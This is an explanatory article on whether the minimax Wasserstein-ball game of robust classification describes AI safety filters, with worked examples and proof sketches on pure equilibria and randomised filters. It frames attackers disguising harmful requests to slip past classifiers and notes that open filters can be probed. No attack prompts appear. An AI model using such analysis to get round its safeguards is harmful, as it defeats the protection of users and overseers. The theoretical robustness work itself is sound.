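# Does the minimax Wasserstein-ball model of robust classification describe AI safety filters, and does it have a pure equilibrium?

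## What does it mean to treat a safety filter as a player in a game?

A safety filter is a classifier that reads requests to an AI model, the model's answers, or both, and blocks what it classes as harmful. People who want harmful answers disguise their requests to get past it. Robust classification, a branch of machine learning, studies classifiers that face this kind of tampering. One theory in the field treats the problem as a game between a designer, who decides which inputs to block, and an attacker, who may move each input by at most a fixed distance. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, proved that the standard two-label version of this game has a pure equilibrium, which means, roughly, that the best classifier never needs to decide at random. They mention applications in autonomous driving, medical imaging and law. Whether the game also describes chatbot filters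 depends on the details of how it is defined.

### The filter and its mistakes

*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post by the AI company Anthropic about one of its Claude models, describes what a safety filter does. Small AI systems called classifiers run alongside the main model and stop it from responding when they detect a potentially dangerous request or output. They miss some harmful requests and block some harmless ones, partly because Anthropic deliberately sets them to block requests that are probably benign. Anthropic calls this band of over-blocking a "safety margin".

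To model this mathematically, let each request be a point in a space, with a distance that measures how much two requests differ. A point can also stand for a whole exchange, since some filters, such as those in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026), read the answer together with the conversation that led to it. The filter is a function that assigns each point 1 (block) or 0 (allow). The points assigned 1 form the block region, A, so choosing a deterministic filter is the same as choosing A. Practitioners draw a similar picture. A diagram in Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* shows requests on either side of a "classifier boundary", with the allowed ones on the left.

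Benign requests follow a distribution p0 and harmful ones a distribution p1. These describe the requests before anyone has altered them. A weight ratio, T, says how much the benign requests count in total relative to the harmful ones, whether because they are more frequent, because an error on them costs more, or both. Under 0-1 loss every error costs one unit and every correct verdict costs nothing, with T doing any weighting. The filter's risk, its expected error, is

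R(A) = T/(T+1) · p0(A) + 1/(T+1) · p1(outside A).

The left-hand term counts benign requests that the filter blocks, and the right-hand term counts harmful ones that it lets through.

In an invented example, requests are points on a line. Benign requests are spread evenly between 0 and 10, harmful ones are spread evenly between 8 and 18, and the two kinds carry equal weight, so T = 1. A filter that blocks everything from 9 upward blocks a tenth of the benign requests and misses a tenth of the harmful ones, so its risk is 0.1. No filter can do better, because the two kinds are equally common at every point between 8 and 10, and any verdict there is wrong half the time. This lowest achievable risk when nobody tampers is called the Bayes error.

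### The attacker's reach

Now let an attacker move any request by at most ε, the budget. A request that starts outside the block region but within ε of it can end up inside, and the reverse holds too. Adversarial risk is the classifier's expected error when every input has moved, within the budget, to where the classifier does worst:

Rε(A) = T/(T+1) · p0(points within ε of A) + 1/(T+1) · p1(points within ε of the outside of A).

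With ε = 1 and the boundary still at 9, the adversary can move every benign request from 8 upward into the block region and every harmful request below 10 out of it. These requests make up a fifth of each kind, so the risk doubles to 0.2. Even a classifier that makes no mistakes on untouched data can have positive adversarial risk. Pydi and Jog point out that this risk can be zero only if the two kinds of request lie at least 2ε apart.

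In the formula, the attacker pushes benign requests into the block region as well as harmful ones out of it. This makes sense for a vandal who wants an image classifier to fail in any way, but less obviously for someone who wants help with malware. It is one of the payoff assumptions that are harder to justify for a real filter.

The model does account for something like the safety margin. Suppose a harmful request that gets through counts three times as much as a benign one that the filter blocks, so T = 1/3. With no attacker, the best filter blocks from 8 upward. Against an attacker with a budget of 1, it blocks from 7, one unit further into benign territory, because the attacker can move a harmful request from 8 to 7. Anthropic has similar reasons for its margin. It wants a request to have to look very clearly safe to get through, so that many jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's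 safeguards) reach only into the margin.

### Two ways to measure how far a distribution has moved

We can also write the attacker's choice as a pair of altered distributions, one for benign requests and one for harmful ones, which makes the game theory easier. This form requires a distance between distributions.

If a hundred requests sit at a single point and one of them moves 50 units while the rest stay where they are, the ordinary Wasserstein distance is the average move, 0.5, and the infinity-Wasserstein distance is the largest move, 50. A family of distances between these two raises each move to a power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. The distance is 5 for p = 2 and approaches 50 as p grows.

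These distances compare distributions rather than tracking individual requests, so they are computed from whichever pairing of old and new positions makes the distance smallest. If the hundred requests had stood at 0, 0.5, 1 and so on up to 49.5, moving the one at 0 to 50 would give the same final arrangement as moving every request up by 0.5, and the infinity distance would be only 0.5. Ignoring which request moved where does no harm here, because the filter's error depends only on where the requests of each kind end up.

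The infinity-Wasserstein ball of radius ε around p1 is the set of all distributions that an attacker can obtain from p1 by moving no mass farther than ε. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) informally explains the ball in the same way. The limit applies to each input separately, so an attacker who leaves ninety-nine requests unchanged still cannot move the hundredth farther than ε. The theory uses the infinity version because research on adversarial examples, inputs altered to make a classifier fail, is usually about whether such an input exists within a specified neighbourhood of a natural one. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) calls this the worst-case question.

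If the budget limits only the average distance, an attacker with an allowance of 0.5 could move one request in a hundred by 50 units, past almost any boundary, and leave the rest unchanged. In *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, Pydi and Jog (2019) proved that an attacker who moves each data point by at most ε causes the same risk for any given classifier as one who picks distributions from the infinity-Wasserstein ball of radius ε. They also proved that an attacker with ε as a budget on the average move causes at least as much risk, and possibly more.

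### Who moves first

The game is zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss. The designer picks A to minimize the error, and the attacker picks the altered distributions p0′ and p1′, each from its own ball, to maximize it. Either player can move first.

If the designer commits first, the attacker sees A and responds with the permitted move that causes the most errors. The designer therefore picks the A with the lowest worst-case error. That error is the minimax value, which equals the lowest adversarial risk that any deterministic filter can achieve. If the attacker commits first, the designer sees the altered distributions and fits the best filter to them, so the attacker picks the distributions for which that filter's error is highest. This error is the maximin value. It can never exceed the minimax value, because seeing the other player's choice before moving cannot hurt.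 When the two values are equal, neither player gains or loses by moving first.

They coincide in the example on the line. If the attacker shifts every benign request up by 1 and every harmful one down by 1, benign requests lie between 1 and 11 and harmful ones between 7 and 17. The overlap grows from two units to four, and the best possible filter has an error of 0.2. That is also the adversarial risk of the filter with its boundary at 9. Against these shifts, the designer cannot improve on that filter by moving the boundary, because any boundary between 7 and 11 also gives 0.2 and any boundary outside that range does worse. The attacker cannot improve either, because every request that can cross the boundary already does. The filter and the shifts are therefore a pure equilibrium, a pair of unrandomised choices in which neither player gains by changing its choice alone.

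Many games have none. The simplest is matching pennies, in which two players each lay down a coin. The player called Even wins if the faces match and Odd wins if they differ. Even's winnings are:

| | Odd shows heads | Odd shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Even shows heads** | +1 | −1 |
| **Even shows tails** | −1 | +1 |

In every cell, one player has lost and would have won by showing the other face, so no cell is an equilibrium. Whoever moves first loses. Even gets −1 if Even must show a coin before Odd chooses, and +1 if Odd must go first. A player who instead chooses at random, showing heads half the time, breaks even on average whatever the opponent does. When both play this way, neither can gain by changing, so this is an equilibrium. It is called a mixed equilibrium because at least one player randomises.

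A filter could be in the same game. Suppose it can screen for only one of two disguises, and an attacker can use only one to hide a harmful request. If the filter always screens for the same disguise, the attacker uses the other.

In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) let the designer choose a probability distribution over classifiers. The attacker knows the probabilities but not which classifier will be drawn, and moves each input to wherever the chance of an error is highest. Being allowed to randomise never raises the lowest achievable risk, because the designer can always put all the probability on one classifier. The randomisation gap is the amount by which randomising lowers that risk. Meunier and colleagues also show that the gap is zero when the attacker's budget is zero, so randomising can help only when there is an attacker.

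Requiring pure strategies mainly constrains the filter, because the attacker can randomize even within a pure strategy. A single altered distribution can move half of the requests at one point to the left and half to the right, which amounts to a coin toss for each request.

### Why it matters whether the equilibrium is pure

Publishing a filter that is in a pure equilibrium does not raise its adversarial risk, because that risk is already calculated for an attacker who knows the block region exactly. The same is true of any deterministic filter judged by its worst case. In a pure equilibrium, the defender also cannot lower the risk by choosing the block region at random and keeping the choice secret, so the randomisation gap is zero. If the attacker uses the equilibrium distributions, every block region has an error at least as high as that of the equilibrium block region. The error of a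 random mixture is an average of these errors, so it is at least as high too.

In a mixed equilibrium, the designer can publish the odds but must hide each draw until the attacker has moved. A filter would therefore need fresh secret randomness for every request, and the same question from the same user might be answered one day and blocked the next. An attacker might simply ask again, a problem large enough to need separate treatment. The guarantee is also weaker. *MAGIC* (2026), which models the attacker and the language model as players who move in turn, notes that safety on average over a random choice allows individual unsafe responses if others compensate for them. An average guarantee is not very reassuring to someone guarding against a single catastrophic answer.

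The effect of publishing a filter matters in practice because some filters are already public. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, which classify content using a policy that the developer writes, are free to download under an open licence, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI unveils new gpt-oss-safeguard models for adaptive content safety*. Anyone can test disguises against a private copy for as long as they like. The theory does not imply that this is harmless. A filter well short of the equilibrium may work partly because attackers don't know its weak points, and publishing it would remove that advantage.

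### Neighbouring games

Game theory was applied to filters well before chatbots. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) covers spam filters, among other cases, and lets both sides adapt fully, whereas an influential earlier model by Dalvi and colleagues let each side adapt only once. It also credits Brückner and colleagues with finding conditions for a unique pure equilibrium in non-zero-sum games that restrict the classifier to a particular form, such as logistic regression.

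The closest recent work on language models is *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2025). It defines a guardrail model as a function from text to {0,1}, as above, and sets it against a generator that rewrites labelled examples in other languages so that the classifier gets them wrong. The paper proves that this game has an equilibrium. But the classifier in the theorem outputs probabilities and is scored by logarithmic loss, which grows with its confidence in the wrong answer. There is also no limit on how far a rewritten example can move from the original. Instead, the generator is penalised, through the Kullback–Leibler divergence, for departing from how a reference generator would write. A very strange rewording is therefore heavily penalised, whereas in the game of Pydi and Jog a move beyond ε is impossible and any move within ε is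 allowed without penalty. These differences matter for whether an equilibrium is pure, because the proof relies on the payoff being convex in the classifier's probabilities, and a choice between whole block regions lacks that convexity.

Other models bound the attacker differently or not at all. The "ε-bounded adversary" in *Mission Impossible* (2024) can change a prompt beyond recognition, because ε limits only how far the rewording can shift the model's distribution of outputs. In *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (2026), the attacker's advantage comes from the number of ways to combine skills, and no distance is involved. In *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025), ε limits how much the attacker can gain by trying other prompts near the current one.

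The payoffs differ too, and one difference shows why the game needs p0. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) analyses a zero-sum game over malicious requests only. Under its assumptions, a defender who refuses everything gets a perfect score, and this strategy forms an equilibrium with any best-responding attacker, even though the resulting system is useless. In the red-teaming game of *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), a bare refusal earns a reward of zero because it is safe but low in quality. The proof that the defender responds safely to any prompt at equilibrium relies on this refusal always being available. In Pydi and Jog's game, by contrast, blocking everything gives a loss of T/(T+1), which is 0.5 when the two kinds of request have equal weight.

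Mathematicians are still working on the distance-bounded game. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) builds on its minimax theorems, and *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) studies closely related risks for two-label classifiers. The theorem is mathematically sound, but nobody appears to have applied this exact game, with 0-1 loss and an infinity-Wasserstein limit on the attacker, to a content filter.

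## When does the game have a pure equilibrium?

The equilibrium result is Theorem 8 in Pydi and Jog's paper. It covers games with two labels and 0-1 loss in which requests are points in d-dimensional Euclidean space and the designer may choose any measurable block region. The distributions p0 and p1, the weight ratio T and the budget ε can be anything. Write

r(A, p0′, p1′) = T/(T+1) · p0′(A) + 1/(T+1) · p1′(outside A)

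for the filter's error once the attacker has replaced p0 with p0′ and p1 with p1′. The theorem is that

max over (p0′, p1′) of min over A of r = min over A of max over (p0′, p1′) of r,

where p0′ and p1′ range over the infinity-Wasserstein balls of radius ε around p0 and p1. The maximin value on the left therefore equals the minimax value on the right. Pydi and Jog also prove that some pair of altered distributions attains the left side and some block region A* attains the right. Equality alone would not guarantee this, since the designer might be able to get ever closer to the lowest risk without any filter reaching it. The region A* and the pair of distributions together form a pure equilibrium.

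A measurable region is, roughly, one with a well-defined volume, and any region an engineer could write down qualifies. The condition is needed because expanding a well-behaved set by ε can produce a less well-behaved one, and then the adversarial risk may be undefined. Pydi and Jog say that some earlier proofs were incorrect because they neglected this detail. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, read Theorem 8 as assuming that p0 and p1 have densities, which rules out weight on single points. They proved a version without that assumption, so the result also holds for a finite list of recorded requests.

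### A worked example

Suppose benign requests are spread evenly between 0 and 4 and harmful ones between 3 and 7, with equal weight on each kind and ε = 1/2. A quarter of each kind lies between 3 and 4, where the two overlap, so the lowest risk with no attacker is 1/8.

If the filter's boundary t is between 2.5 and 4.5, the attacker can move benign requests above t − 1/2 into the block region and harmful requests below t + 1/2 out of it. These make up (4.5 − t)/4 of benign requests and (t − 2.5)/4 of harmful ones. The two shares always add up to 1/2, so the adversarial risk is 1/4 for every boundary in this range. Outside the range it is higher.

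No block region, even one with gaps or islands, can do better than the best single boundary. Suppose the attacker moves first and shifts each kind by 1/2 towards the other. Benign requests now lie between 0.5 and 4.5 and harmful ones between 2.5 and 6.5. Between 2.5 and 4.5 the two kinds are equally common, and half of each kind lies there. Any block region misclassifies half of the requests in that range, so its error is at least 1/4. Every boundary from 2.5 to 4.5 is therefore in equilibrium with this pair of shifts.

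The right shifts are easy to guess in this example. Theorem 8 guarantees that a matching attack and filter exist even in thousands of dimensions, where nobody could guess them.

### How the proof works

The proof starts with a fixed block region A. As the previous section noted, an attacker who picks distributions from the ball can do the same damage as one who moves each request by at most ε. So the largest value of p0′(A) over the ball is p0(Aᵉ), where Aᵉ is A expanded by ε in every direction, and the same holds for harmful requests and the outside of A. We can therefore compute the attacker's maximum damage from the two expanded sets, without searching over the infinitely many distributions in the ball.

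Next, Pydi and Jog consider the function v that maps each region A to p0(Aᵉ). Like a probability, v is 0 on the empty set and 1 on the whole space, and its value on a set is never less than its value on a subset. Along a growing sequence of sets, the values converge to the value of the union, and along a shrinking sequence of closed sets, they converge to the value of the intersection. These properties make v a capacity. Unlike a probability, v need not give the union of two disjoint sets the sum of their values. In the example, the single points 1 and 1.5 expand to the intervals from 0.5 to 1.5 and from 1 to 2, which each hold a quarter of the benign requests. The two points together expand to the interval from 0.5 to 2, which holds three eighths of the requests rather than half, because the two intervals overlap.

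A capacity is 2-alternating if, for any two sets A and B,

v(A ∪ B) + v(A ∩ B) ≤ v(A) + v(B).

For a probability, the two sides are always equal. For v, the inequality holds because expanding a union gives the union of the expansions, while expanding an intersection gives a set that lies inside the intersection of the expansions. That set may be smaller than the intersection of the expansions, since a request can be near A and near B without being near any point they share.

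The inequality has a direct meaning for filters. Applying it to both parts of the adversarial risk gives

Rε(A ∪ B) + Rε(A ∩ B) ≤ Rε(A) + Rε(B).

We can combine any two filters to make a third that blocks whatever either blocks, and a fourth that blocks only what both block. On average, the two new filters are at least as robust as the original two. Matching pennies lacks this structure because heads and tails can't be combined into another option.

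The last step uses a theory that Peter Huber and Volker Strassen published in 1973. It covers tests that decide which of two distributions produced some data when each distribution is known only to lie in a certain set. If 2-alternating capacities describe the two sets, there is an optimal test, which here is the block region A*. There is also a least favourable pair, a distribution q0 from the first set and a distribution q1 from the second that are as hard to tell apart as the sets allow. The lowest error any filter can achieve against this pair equals the minimax value.

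If the attacker commits to q0 and q1, the designer's best reply has an error equal to the minimax value, so the maximin value is at least that high. It can never be higher, so the two are equal. The error of A* against q0 and q1 also equals this value, because no filter has a lower error against them and A* never has a higher one against any attack. Neither player can gain by changing its choice, so A* together with q0 and q1 is a pure equilibrium.

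The capacity's convergence along shrinking closed sets relies on a property of Euclidean space. If a request lies within ε of every set in such a sequence, it lies within ε of their intersection only if the sets' points near the request accumulate somewhere. In d-dimensional space, points that stay within a bounded distance always do. In more general spaces this can fail, and the expanded sets may not be measurable, which is the reason Pydi and Jog give for using a different proof there.

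### How high the risk is

When the two kinds of request have equal weight, there is a formula for the value of the game:

lowest adversarial risk = (1 − D)/2.

If we pair every benign request with a harmful one, splitting weight where necessary, D is the smallest achievable share of pairs that are more than 2ε apart. Pydi and Jog (2019) proved the formula with standard tools from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving mass from one distribution to another as efficiently as possible, and credit Bhagoji and colleagues with a similar result.

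In the attacker's half of the proof, the attacker takes a benign and a harmful request that are at most 2ε apart and moves both to the point halfway between them. The filter must treat them alike there, so it gets one wrong. The attacker can do this to a share 1 − D of the pairs. Benign and harmful requests each have weight one half, so the attacker can force a risk of at least (1 − D)/2.

The designer's half starts from the fact that requests can fail to pair up only if some group of harmful requests, B, has too few benign ones within 2ε. Strassen's 1965 theorem implies that D equals the largest such shortage, which is the highest value of p1(B) minus p0(B expanded by 2ε). The designer can take the B with the largest shortage and block everything within ε of it. The attacker cannot move anything in B out of this region, and only benign requests within 2ε of B can enter it, so the risk is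 at most (1 − D)/2.

In the uniform example, B is the set of harmful requests from 5 to 7. It contains half of all harmful requests, and every benign request is at least 1 away from it, so D = 1/2 and the risk is 1/4. Blocking B expanded by 1/2 puts the boundary at 4.5, one end of the range found earlier. With no attacker, D is the ordinary total variation distance between the two distributions, which is 3/4, and the formula again gives a risk of 1/8.

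Pydi and Jog generalised Strassen's theorem to unequal weights. If benign requests have T times the weight of harmful ones and T is at least 1, the attacker has more benign weight than it needs for pairing and can use the best-placed part. The lowest risk is then 1/(T+1) times the share of harmful requests that can be paired with benign ones within 2ε. With T = 3 in the example, half of the harmful requests can be paired, so the risk is 1/8. When harmful requests have more weight, the same formula applies with the labels exchanged.

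An equilibrium filter can still be useless. If ε = 1.5 in the example, the attacker can shift the two kinds until they coincide. D is then 0, the lowest risk is 1/2, and the designer can do no better than block everything. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* contains a similar case with two bell curves of equal weight and spread. The boundary halfway between their centres is optimal until ε reaches half the distance between them, and after that the optimal filters block everything or nothing. Pydi and Jog (2019) calculated the lowest possible risk for four standard image datasets and found values above zero, so no classifier could be entirely accurate under the attacks they considered, even on the images used to train it.

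### Spaces with midpoints

The pairing argument requires a space with the midpoint property, which means that for any two points, some third point lies at exactly half their distance from each. The space need not be Euclidean, since every space whose distance comes from a norm has this property, including spaces of infinite dimension.

For complete, separable spaces with the midpoint property, Pydi and Jog prove that the maximin and minimax values are equal for any T. With equal weights, they also prove that a worst pair of altered distributions exists. They do not prove that an optimal block region exists, because filters may approach the largest shortage in Strassen's theorem without any filter reaching it. With unequal weights, they do not prove that either the region or the pair exists.

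In every case, the game still has a δ-approximate equilibrium for every δ > 0, meaning a filter and an attack from which neither player can gain more than δ by switching alone. For engineering purposes this is nearly as good as an exact equilibrium, because nobody measures a filter's error precisely enough for a very small δ to matter.

The formula can fail in a space without midpoints. Suppose requests can lie only at whole numbers, with all benign ones at 0, all harmful ones at 1, and ε = 1/2. The two points are exactly 2ε apart, so D = 0 and the formula gives a risk of 1/2. But no request can move, because the nearest other point is farther away than ε, so a filter that blocks only the point 1 never errs. Text has the same problem if distance is the number of edits, because no text lies halfway between two texts that are one edit apart. A different argument is more useful for text.

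### Why randomising does not help

In *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) give an elementary reason why a two-label filter gains nothing from randomising. A randomised filter can be described by a function h, where h(x) is the probability that the filter blocks a request at x. For any α between 0 and 1, the filter has a deterministic threshold version that blocks a request at x whenever h(x) is greater than α.

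For a harmful request, the attacker knows h but not the outcome of the draw, so the best move is to the reachable point where h is lowest. If h is 0.2 there, the request gets past the randomised filter with probability 0.8. The same request can get past every threshold version whose α is 0.2 or more, which is 80 per cent of them. For a benign request, the attacker moves to the reachable point where h is highest. If h is 0.7 there, the randomised filter blocks the request with probability 0.7, and the 70 per cent of threshold versions whose α is below 0.7 block it too.

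The randomised filter's adversarial risk is therefore at least the average of its threshold versions' risks. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove this, and also prove that the two are equal when h is continuous or takes finitely many values. At least one threshold version has a risk no higher than the average, so it does at least as well as the randomised filter.

The argument works because a single destination is the worst for all the threshold versions at once. Randomising helps only when the attacker needs different moves to beat different filters, which can easily happen with two arbitrary filters. Suppose all harmful requests start at 0, half of the benign ones start at −2 and half at 2, ε = 1, and harmful and benign requests have equal weight. An attacker can disguise a harmful request by moving it left to −1 or right to 1.

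| Filter | Benign requests blocked | Harmful requests allowed | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allows only −1 and below | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Allows only 1 and above | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Tosses a coin between these two | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Blocks if either would block | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Blocks only if both would block | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The coin toss has lower risk than either of the filters it is made from, because the attacker must choose a side before the coin lands. But its threshold versions, the filters in the last two rows, each have the same risk as the coin toss. The inequality for unions and intersections in the proof of Theorem 8 extends this comparison to any two filters.

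With more filters, the threshold versions are votes. If a system picks one of three filters at random for each request, its three useful threshold versions block when at least one, at least two or all three filters would. At least one of these votes is as robust as the random pick, although a vote may require running all three filters, while the random pick runs only one. Another common defence adds random noise to the input before classifying it. Its threshold versions block an input when more than a share α of the input's noisy copies would be blocked. With α = 1/2 this is randomised smoothing, an established method for making classifiers provably robust.

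The averaging argument does not depend on distance. Each request needs a set of places the attacker can move it to, and these sets can take any form. They can differ between benign and harmful requests, and benign requests might have no permitted moves. The argument does require that there are two labels and that the designer is free to use the threshold versions. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues show that, for random choices among finitely many filters, it is enough that every union and intersection of available block regions is also available. Theoretical results that favour randomising typically restrict the designer's options or change the attacker's constraint, so they do not contradict this one.

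Averaging shows only that the randomisation gap is zero. A pure equilibrium also requires a single attack against which no filter can achieve less than the minimax risk. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such an attack exists when the number of possible requests is finite, as it is for texts of limited length.

Suppose the designer can choose any blocking probability for each text, and the attacker can divide each text's weight in any proportions among its permitted rewordings. With one player's choice fixed, the expected error is a weighted sum of the other player's probabilities or proportions. Any average of two permitted choices is also permitted. These are the conditions of von Neumann's minimax theorem, so the game has an equilibrium, though its filter may be randomised. Replacing that filter with its best threshold version does not raise the worst-case risk. It cannot lower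 the risk either, because every filter has at least this risk against the equilibrium attack. The threshold version and the attack therefore form a pure equilibrium.

For text of limited length, then, a pure equilibrium exists as long as each request has a fixed list of permitted rewordings. We don't need to find a suitable distance between texts, and texts don't need to have midpoints. The proof gives no practical way to find the filter, since the number of possible texts is astronomical.

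### What "pure" means for each player

The designer's pure strategy is one block region, and the attacker's is one altered distribution for each kind of request. Even with a pure strategy, the attacker can send requests from the same starting point to different places. Pydi and Jog (2019) define the attacker this way, allowing it to use a random rule to choose where each request goes.

Without this freedom, the game may have no equilibrium. In the example with harmful requests at 0, the lowest adversarial risk of any filter is 1/2. An attacker who moves first can force that risk by sending half of the harmful requests to −1 and half to 1, and moving the benign requests from −2 to −1 and from 2 to 1. Each point then holds equal numbers of harmful and benign requests. If the attacker had to send all the harmful requests to one point, say 1, it could move only half of the benign requests there.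 The designer would block that point and allow everything else, for an error of 1/4. The attacker would then do half as much damage moving first as moving second, so there would be no equilibrium.

An attacker who moves second never needs to split requests in this way. Pydi and Jog show that against any fixed (Borel) block region, a rule that sends each starting point to a single destination does as much damage as any altered distribution. Splitting matters only when one attack has to work against every filter at once. In practice, two groups of users who hide the same request in different ways produce the same distribution as one attacker who chooses at random.

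### When several filters are optimal

The equilibrium need not be unique. In the uniform example, any boundary from 2.5 to 4.5 is optimal. The attacker can also play optimally in more than one way. It can shift every request, or move only the pairs that can meet and leave the benign requests below 2 and the harmful ones above 5 where they are. The players do not have to coordinate, because in a zero-sum game any optimal filter forms an equilibrium with any optimal attack.

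The attack can create this multiplicity. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* gives an example in which requests are spread evenly from −1 to 1. A quarter of the requests below 0 are harmful, as are three quarters of those above 0. With no attacker, the only optimal boundary is 0. For any positive attack budget ε up to 1/3, every boundary between −ε and ε is optimal.

Filters with the same worst-case risk can have different risks when nobody attacks. In the uniform example, the risk without an attack is 1/8 for a boundary between 3 and 4, and 3/16 for a boundary at 2.5 or 4.5. A designer can therefore choose the filter that makes fewer errors on ordinary traffic without increasing the worst-case risk. *A Notion of Uniqueness* recommends this kind of selection to reduce the usual trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

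The same paper gives two conditions for checking whether a filter and an attack are in equilibrium. The attack must do as much damage to this filter as any permitted attack could, and the filter must give each altered request the verdict that suits whichever kind, benign or harmful, is more common at that point. Both conditions are necessary. Suppose a filter in the uniform example alternates between very narrow strips of blocking and allowing from 2.5 to 4.5. Its error against the half-unit shifts is 1/4, the lowest possible, because the two kinds are equally common there and either verdict is equally good. But almost every benign request above 2 is within reach of a blocked strip, and almost every harmful request below 5 is within reach of an allowed one. The filter's adversarial risk is therefore about 1/2, so the half-unit shifts fail the first condition.

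*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* restates the condition for uniqueness for distributions with densities. The optimal region is unique, apart from changes that never affect the risk, exactly when some optimal attack puts no weight where the two kinds are equally common. In the uniform example with equal weights, such ties occur everywhere from 2.5 to 4.5. If T is even slightly above 1, the ties disappear and the only optimal boundary is 4.5, while if T is slightly below 1, it is 2.5.

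So a small change in how the designer weighs the two kinds of error can move the best boundary across half the range of benign requests. But choosing the wrong end adds little adversarial risk. At T = 1.1, the risk is about 0.24 with the boundary at 4.5 and about 0.26 with the boundary at 2.5.

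## Does the pure equilibrium survive when the classifier or the attacker is restricted?

Theorem 8 is compatible with two papers that seem to contradict it, because they study different games. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proved in *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* that a two-label game between a classifier and an attacker has no pure equilibrium, but their game penalises the attacker for moving requests. A year later, Meunier and colleagues gave an example in which tossing a coin between two classifiers is more robust than using either one, but the designer in that example has only those two to choose from. They also proved that equilibria exist when the designer may randomise.

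### An attacker who pays to move

Pinot and colleagues keep the hard limit ε and add a penalty on top of it. If the attacker's moves produce an error rate of r, the attacker's payoff is

r − λΩ,

where λ lies between 0 and 1 and Ω measures how much the attacker has changed. In one version Ω is the share of requests that the attacker alters, and in another it is the average distance by which the attacker moves them. The penalty stands for limits on the attacker's resources and for the risk of detection. The designer tries to make the same quantity as small as possible.

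The uniform example from the previous section shows what goes wrong. Benign requests lie between 0 and 4, harmful ones between 3 and 7, and ε = 1/2. If the filter's boundary is at 3.5 and the attacker is penalized for each altered request, the attacker moves only the requests whose verdict will change. Benign requests between 3 and 3.5 go up by half a unit, and harmful ones between 3.5 and 4 go down by half a unit. All other requests stay put, including the benign ones above 3.5, which the filter already blocks. After the attack, only harmful requests remain between 3 and 3.5, and only benign ones between 3.5 and 4. A designer who sees this can eliminate all errors by reversing the verdict in both intervals. The attacker would then want a different attack, and the two would keep responding to each other.

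The proof by Pinot and colleagues works the same way for any filter that has a boundary. Harmful requests in a strip just inside the block region can escape, and the attacker moves all of them out. The attacker leaves the benign requests in the strip because the filter already blocks them by mistake, so moving them would incur a penalty with no gain. The strip then contains more benign requests than harmful ones, so the filter is no longer the best reply to the attack. Pinot and colleagues assume that both kinds of request occur everywhere in the space, which guarantees that the strip contains some benign requests.

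Without a penalty, the attacker loses nothing by making moves that don't help against the current filter. In the equilibrium of half-unit shifts, harmful requests between 4 and 4.5 move to between 3.5 and 4, where a filter with its boundary at 3.5 still blocks them. Because those requests are there, the designer wouldn't gain by allowing that range. Even a tiny penalty rules out these moves. Pinot and colleagues acknowledge that such an equilibrium exists without the penalty, but they call it trivial and consider it unrealistic for an attacker to alter everything.

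Randomising can help the filter when the attacker incurs a penalty for each altered request. Suppose that all harmful requests use one text and all benign requests use another, in equal proportion. The attacker can swap either text for the other, with a penalty of λ = 0.2 per altered request. If the filter blocks only the harmful text, the attacker swaps everything and gets a payoff of 0.8. If the filter blocks both texts or neither, the payoff is 0.5. If the filter instead blocks the harmful text with probability 0.6 and the benign text with probability 0.4, it misclassifies each kind of request with probability 0.4. A swap would raise that probability to 0.6, but the increase of 0.2 equals the penalty, so the attacker's payoff never exceeds 0.4. Randomising helps here because the attacker incurs the full penalty for a swap that works only some of the time. The threshold argument from the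 previous section fails in this case because it ignores the penalty.

Pinot and colleagues prove more generally that every deterministic classifier has a higher penalised risk than some mixture of itself and the best reply to the attack on it.

Still, the lack of an exact pure equilibrium hardly matters when the penalty is small. Suppose a filter and an attack form a pure equilibrium without a penalty, and we then add a penalty of λ times the share of requests altered. The designer still cannot gain by switching filters, because the penalty does not depend on the filter. The attacker can gain only by reducing the penalty, which is at most λ. If λ is 0.01, neither player can gain more than one percentage point by switching.

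### A designer with two filters

Meunier and colleagues impose no such penalty. In their example, requests lie on a line and ε = 1. Let the label −1 mean harmful and +1 mean benign. Harmful requests have half of the total weight and sit at 0. Benign requests have the other half, split equally between the points −1 and 1. The designer has two filters. The left filter allows only requests below −1/2, and the right filter allows only requests above 1/2.

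Against the left filter, the attacker moves the harmful requests from 0 to −1, where the filter allows them, and the benign ones from −1 to 0, where it blocks them. The filter already blocks the benign requests at 1. It therefore misclassifies every request, and the adversarial risk is 1. The right filter has the same risk by symmetry.

If the designer chooses between the two filters by a coin toss, the attacker can still move all the benign requests to 0, where both filters block them. But each harmful request must go left or right before the coin lands, so it gets through only half the time. The risk is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. An attacker who moves first can force the same risk by sending half of the harmful requests left and half right. This attack and the coin toss form a mixed equilibrium, and with only these two filters there is no pure equilibrium.

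Suppose the designer also has a third filter, which blocks everything. Whatever the attacker does, this filter gets every benign request wrong and every harmful one right, so its risk is 1/2. No filter can do better against an attacker who moves all the benign requests to 0, because the benign and harmful requests then coincide. Blocking everything and this attack therefore form a pure equilibrium, with a lower risk than the coin toss.

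The third filter is just the right filter with its cut-off moved from 1/2 to 100, and it blocks everything within the attacker's reach. The designer needed to randomize only because there were so few filters to choose from.

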